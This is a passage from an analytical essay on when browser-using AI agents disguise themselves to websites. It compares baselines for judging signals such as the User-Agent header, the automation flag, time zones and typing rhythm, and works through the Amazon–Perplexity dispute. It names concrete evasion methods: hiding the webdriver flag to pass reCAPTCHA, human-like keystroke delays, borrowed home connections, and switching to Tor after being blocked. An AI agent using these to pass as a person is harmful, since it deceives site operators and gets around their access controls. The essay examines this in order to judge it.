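This baseline is the easiest to apply. A judge can install a fresh copy of the browser, log what it sends and compare that with the agent's visit, without guessing at anyone's motives. The judge would also rightly clear the woman with the laptop, who may never have heard of a User-Agent header.

A baseline of unchanged settings fails when the maker builds the disguise in. Browser Use, the company behind the open-source agent of that name, says it maintains its own version of Chromium, with dozens of changes, for its "anti-detect browser for automation". It wants sites to find "genuinely nothing to detect". If a customer who uses this browser with its settings unchanged counts as doing nothing, then any disguise counts as honest once somebody sells it ready-made.

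Defaults also change for reasons unrelated to honesty. In a GitHub issue, a user of Rod, a browser-control library, noticed that a change meant to fix a different bug had removed a line hiding the automation flag. Someone who installed the new version and changed nothing else would have gone from hiding the flag to showing it, and it would be odd to say that they were doing nothing both times.

### What most browsers send

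Site operators infer what a signal means from the visitors who usually send it, so it makes some sense to treat the most common output as neutral. This would explain why nobody objects to the word "Mozilla" in Chrome's header.

A baseline of what most visitors send can favor a disguise, because a disguise usually consists of sending the same thing. If a man edits the header of a rare Linux browser so that it names Chrome on Windows, the header becomes false, but he has less to explain by this measure because he has moved closer to the majority. A provider that signs its agent's requests has more to explain, even though the signature helps identify the agent, because hardly any browser signs its requests.

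### What the standards prescribe

Standards are public, predate any particular dispute, and apply equally to every browser maker. For a browser in a WebDriver session, W3C's rule on the automation flag is clear, and neither the site nor the developer can adjust it to suit itself.

Even a person who books a flight by hand in Chrome departs from the advice in RFC 9110, because Chrome's User-Agent header contains Safari's name. But the HTML standard requires Chrome to give page scripts the application name "Netscape". If the standards set the baseline, the borrowed name in the header is a disguise and the false name in the script field isn't, although both exist because of the same old habits of websites. The standards also offer little guidance on the signals that best separate agents from people, and none on typing speed.

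### What the site expects

Deception depends on what the recipient comes to believe, so it makes sense to start with what the recipient expects. Some services publish their expectations. API Evangelist, which catalogues the interfaces that companies offer to other people's programs, found 71 providers that mention the User-Agent header in their published specifications, usually to require it. A developer who sends one of these providers a made-up name in that header can't claim not to know that it matters.

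An airline's website comes with no such specification. The airline's expectations of a visitor are partly a guess about its traffic, which becomes less reliable as more customers use agents, and partly a wish about how people should use the site, which can cover almost anything. According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity's appeal, Facebook invoked anti-hacking laws in 2020 to threaten the makers of the Friendly Social Browser because their browser changed how people experienced Facebook. Facebook presumably expected visitors to see its pages as designed. If its expectations were the baseline, everyone who used Friendly would have been posing as an ordinary Facebook user.

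### What an operator would send if detection didn't matter

The remaining candidate baseline is what this operator would have sent if sites treated agents and people alike, so that he had no reason to care about being recognised. A judge can apply this indifference test to one setting at a time.

Running the agent in the user's own Chrome passes because the agent needs her logins, and using her home connection passes because her laptop already uses it. But an operator who runs the agent in a data centre would have little reason to rent a stranger's home connection if the data centre's own address worked as well, unless he needed to see local prices.

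Leaving out a label passes at first, because adding one takes work and an operator who doesn't care about being recognised has no reason to do it. Once a site asks for a label, though, such an operator would probably add a word to the header rather than argue with Amazon's lawyers, so a refusal needs another explanation. The operator may, for example, object on principle to sites dictating what software people use.

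The test misses false signals that result from carelessness. Suppose a developer fixes the time zone at New York only so that the model sees consistent times on every page. He would have done so whether or not sites cared about agents, but a customer in Denver is still sending the airline a false time zone. A judge therefore has to check separately whether each signal is true.

Nobody can observe what an operator would have done in a different world, either. The other baselines can provide evidence, since a departure from the shipped settings needs an explanation, and so does a false value that matches the majority's. Despite these limits, indifference is the best of the five baselines because only it can distinguish between two operators who send identical data for opposite reasons.

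### Whether a default is a choice

A site operator can object that building a product on a stock browser is a deliberate choice. Amazon's complaint, as quoted by LexisNexis, accuses Perplexity of having "purposely configured" Comet not to identify its agent. The objection is most convincing against a company with many agents in use, which can hardly say that it never considered the question, whereas an individual may never think about request headers. Wang and colleagues put the user base of Claude's extension at 6 million, and a single decision at Anthropic about a label could change what sites receive from all of them.

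The developer replies that ordinary reasons explain the choice. Pages work in Chrome, and customers already have it and are already logged in. Someone who chooses a thing also doesn't necessarily choose it for every effect it has. A firm that buys white vans gets vans that look like everybody else's, but it probably buys them because they are cheap and easy to resell.

The objection shows that the company is responsible for the default and can't excuse itself by saying it did nothing. It doesn't show that the default is a disguise, because adding a label would also have been a choice. The reply explains the use of Chrome but not the missing label, since Google's hosted agent sends all the words that sites look for and also its own name.

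The reply is weaker still for a company that runs thousands of browsers on its own servers. The customer's logins are on her laptop, not in the company's data centre. The company also controls every machine, so it could sign its requests without sending a private key to anyone. If it sends plain Chrome headers anyway, a judge should expect it to explain why.

A developer can have respectable reasons for leaving out the label that identifies an agent. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a website that recognises an agent could show it a page that people never see, and how an attacker who works out which model is behind the agent could tailor the attack to that model. A developer who leaves out the label for this reason does want the agent to go unrecognised, but to protect his customer from an attacker rather than to get round an airline's rules. Leaving it out gives an extension only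 limited protection, because a page can test for the extension's ID or for files that it loads.

### What would show the motive

Design records are the best evidence of motive, since programmers often write down why they changed something. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, starts Chrome with a setting that turns off the automation flag, and a comment in the code begins with the word "Stealth". The change note in OpenClaw's *fix(browser): hide navigator.webdriver from reCAPTCHA v3 detection* gives the purpose as reducing "automation detection issues" on sites protected by reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service.

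Other records show less. A copy of Browser Use's source code on Glama lists the same setting under "added by us", near others that turn off Chrome's syncing and set its colour theme. That suggests who turned the flag off but not why. The company's advertisement for an undetectable browser makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it concerns a separate product, so a judge would want to see the discussion about the change.

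There can be innocent reasons to avoid a browser's automation defaults. According to *Edge Flags for Tooling*, Chromium's automation switch turns off several features as well as setting the flag to true, and some projects avoid it. One is web-platform-tests, a shared collection of browser tests. Its tests run on pages written for the purpose, so there is no outside site to mislead. BrowserStack, which sells browser testing, lists debugging and trying out particular configurations as reasons to drop Playwright's default launch settings. An operator with a reason like these should be able to say which default caused the problem.

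Timing is weaker evidence, but outsiders can often obtain it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint dates the block on Comet to 19 August 2025. Perplexity can attribute the missing label before that day to Comet's ordinary design, but the release that Amazon says followed within 24 hours needs a separate explanation. If Perplexity had scheduled that release in July and it contained forty unrelated changes, the timing would mean little.

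An operator's response to a changed default can also show whether they care about being detected. The Rod user found that his work on a website failed once the library stopped hiding the flag, and succeeded again when he added the setting that hid it. He would have had no reason to restore the setting if he didn't care about detection, though he misled nobody if the site was his own.

The strongest evidence would be a company labeling its agent only some of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that companies whose agents sign requests can choose when to sign. If a company signed its agent's requests everywhere except at airlines that turn agents away, it would have shown that it could identify its agent and that it stopped when doing so would lose it access.

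### Who answers for a default

Several parties can affect a single value. Google decides what Chrome sends, a framework's author decides how Chrome starts, a developer chooses the framework, and the user asks the agent to find a flight. These roles can overlap. For example, Browser Use's documentation explains how the person running the agent can connect it to an installed copy of Chrome and add launch settings.

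The fairest rule is that whoever chooses a value is responsible for their reason for choosing it. Google is responsible for the accuracy of Chrome's header, but not for what a stranger's extension does in Chrome. It has more responsibility when its own agent runs there, because it then controls both what the browser sends and what the agent does. A framework author who turns off the flag to get agents past detection has chosen the false value, even if thousands of other people send the same one.

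A developer who picked that framework for its good documentation and didn't know about the flag has deceived nobody. Once he finds out, he can restore the flag or take responsibility for leaving it off. If he picked the framework because its makers promised that sites wouldn't notice it, he shares the blame from the start.

The woman is the least responsible because she can't see the headers or the flag's value. But she is responsible for her instructions, so if she tells the agent to make sure the airline doesn't notice it, she has chosen to hide it.

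Courts may divide responsibility differently, because under a statute they usually have to decide who performed a particular act. In his comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, in which the court held that customers of a video recording service made the recordings themselves because they pressed the button. That test is sensible for recordings but works badly for a header, since the woman has no button that controls how Chrome or the agent identifies itself.

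EFF, in a brief that Mozilla joined, warns against making toolmakers liable for what people do with their tools. It argues that such a rule would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers. That danger is real if developers are liable for every use of their products. It is much smaller if they are liable only for settings they chose in order to mislead, because the maker of a screen reader doesn't choose settings to make an airline mistake its user for somebody else.

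### Eight ways to book the same flight

Each cell in the table below gives two answers, separated by a slash. The first is whether the setup impersonates another product, and the second is whether it impersonates a person. In every setup, the airline hasn't asked agents to identify themselves, and the operator has ordinary reasons unless the setup suggests otherwise. The answers don't take into account words such as "Mozilla" and "Safari" that a browser sends regardless of who is using it.

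| Setup | As shipped | Most browsers | Standards | Site's expectation | Indifferent operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's Chrome | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / Yes | No / No |
| Chromium-based AI browser using Chrome's name | No / No | No / No | Yes / No | Doubtful / Yes | Doubtful / No |
| Framework, automation flag on | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / No |
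| Framework, flag off by its maker's default | No / No | No / No | No / Doubtful | No / Yes | No / Depends on the maker's reason |
| Framework, flag switched off by the operator | No / Yes | No / No | No / Doubtful | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Hosted browser with signed requests | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| Agent inside Tor Browser | No / No | No / No | Doubtful / No | No / No | No / No |
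| Stock browser with an invented time zone and human-like typing delays | No / Yes | No / No | No / No | No / Yes | No / Yes |

All five baselines give the same results for the framework with its flag on and the hosted browser with signed requests. The results for Tor Browser also match, apart from a doubt about its name. No setup counts as impersonation under all five baselines, because the column for most browsers contains no "Yes". An operator who copies the majority always matches that baseline. Nearly all the differences concern the person. On the product, the results differ only for the AI browser and Tor Browser.

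**An extension in the user's Chrome.** This setup is non-disclosure. Only the airline's expectation counts against it. The product name and the flag are accurate, and the developer chose the user's browser because the user is already logged in to sites there. The verdict would change if he had chosen an extension because sites were blocking his hosted agent.

**A Chromium-based AI browser using Chrome's name.** The name is false under every baseline. The "as shipped" entry is "No" only because the maker ships the browser with that name. The answer for an indifferent operator is in doubt because compatibility explains the name better in the old header than in the newer brand list. The maker has a false product name to correct or explain. On the question of impersonating a person, this browser is in the same position as the extension, and the agent's part in the visit is a matter of non-disclosure.

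**A framework with its automation flag on** lets any site that checks the flag detect that software is in control. An airline that never checks it may still mistake the visitor for a human customer, but the operator has hidden nothing. This setup involves no impersonation, even if the operator left the flag on out of laziness.

**A framework with the flag off by its maker's default.** "As shipped" is ambiguous here because Google ships Chrome to report "true" in automation mode, while the framework's author sets it to report "false". The table uses the framework as shipped, since that is what the operator installed. W3C's rule clearly applies only if the framework works through WebDriver, so the result under the standards is doubtful. If the author's notes resemble OpenClaw's, the author has arranged for programs to pass as people, and his default is impersonation. An operator who doesn't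 know about the default is sending a false value that he should correct when he finds out.

**The operator switches off the framework's flag.** The airline receives the same data as in the previous case, but here the person running the agent made the change, and the site belongs to someone else. Unless there is a specific technical reason, the likely purpose is to make the airline treat the program as a customer, which is impersonation of a person even though the browser really is Chrome.

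**A hosted browser with signed requests.** The signature identifies the agent's operator, so the visit doesn't pose as a customer's own. The provider isn't deceiving the airline if the airline's equipment can't read the signature. A false platform in the other headers, like the one Willison logged, would still be an error to fix.

**An agent inside Tor Browser.** Tor Browser identifies itself as Firefox, which is loosely true because it is a modified Firefox. The airline can tell that the visitor is using Tor but not that the visitor is an agent, so this is non-disclosure. If the operator switched to Tor only because the airline had blocked his agent, he would fail the indifference test, as would anyone who changes how they appear to a site to get past a refusal.

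**A stock browser with an invented time zone and human-like typing delays.** The browser still correctly identifies itself as Chrome, so it isn't impersonating another product, but the time zone is a false detail about the device. A delay between keystrokes can be innocent, because a form may lose characters that arrive too fast, but no form needs gaps as long and uneven as a person's. The only plausible purpose of that pattern is to pass for a person on sites that record typing. This is the clearest impersonation of the eight setups, and the standards don't cover it at all.

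### Common errors of judgement

An agent can go undetected without being disguised, though people often confuse the two. Six agents got past Cloudflare's free controls, which tells us about the controls but not about anybody's intentions. Kang and colleagues come close to this error when they write that agents increasingly mimic human browsing "to evade bot detection". But in those tests, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI openly named headless Chrome and left out the usual header listing the user's languages. A developer who wanted an agent to pass for a person would have fixed both first.

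It is just as easy to mistake an inconsistency for a forgery. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of Browser Use's requests broke their rules for the headers that describe how a request began, and they called this highly suspicious. One rule counts any page load without Sec-Fetch-User as a violation, on the reasoning that a user always initiates such a load. But Chrome sends that header to mark a user's gesture, so omitting it is accurate when software opens a page without one. Some of the requests they flagged may therefore have been more accurate than the ones that passed.

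Harm isn't evidence of disguise either. Educated Guesswork treats three parts of Amazon's complaint as quite different issues: security flaws in Comet, the loss of a personalised shopping experience, and Comet's use of Chrome's name. A correctly labelled agent could still order the wrong thing, while one that imitates a customer, even her typing rhythm, may simply buy the ticket she asked for.

A good cause doesn't make a disguise honest either. EFF's brief describes how ProPublica journalists investigated Amazon with a program that simulated a shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Most people will think the deception was justified. But anyone who says it wasn't deception because the journalists meant well will have trouble explaining what is wrong when a ticket tout uses the same technique.
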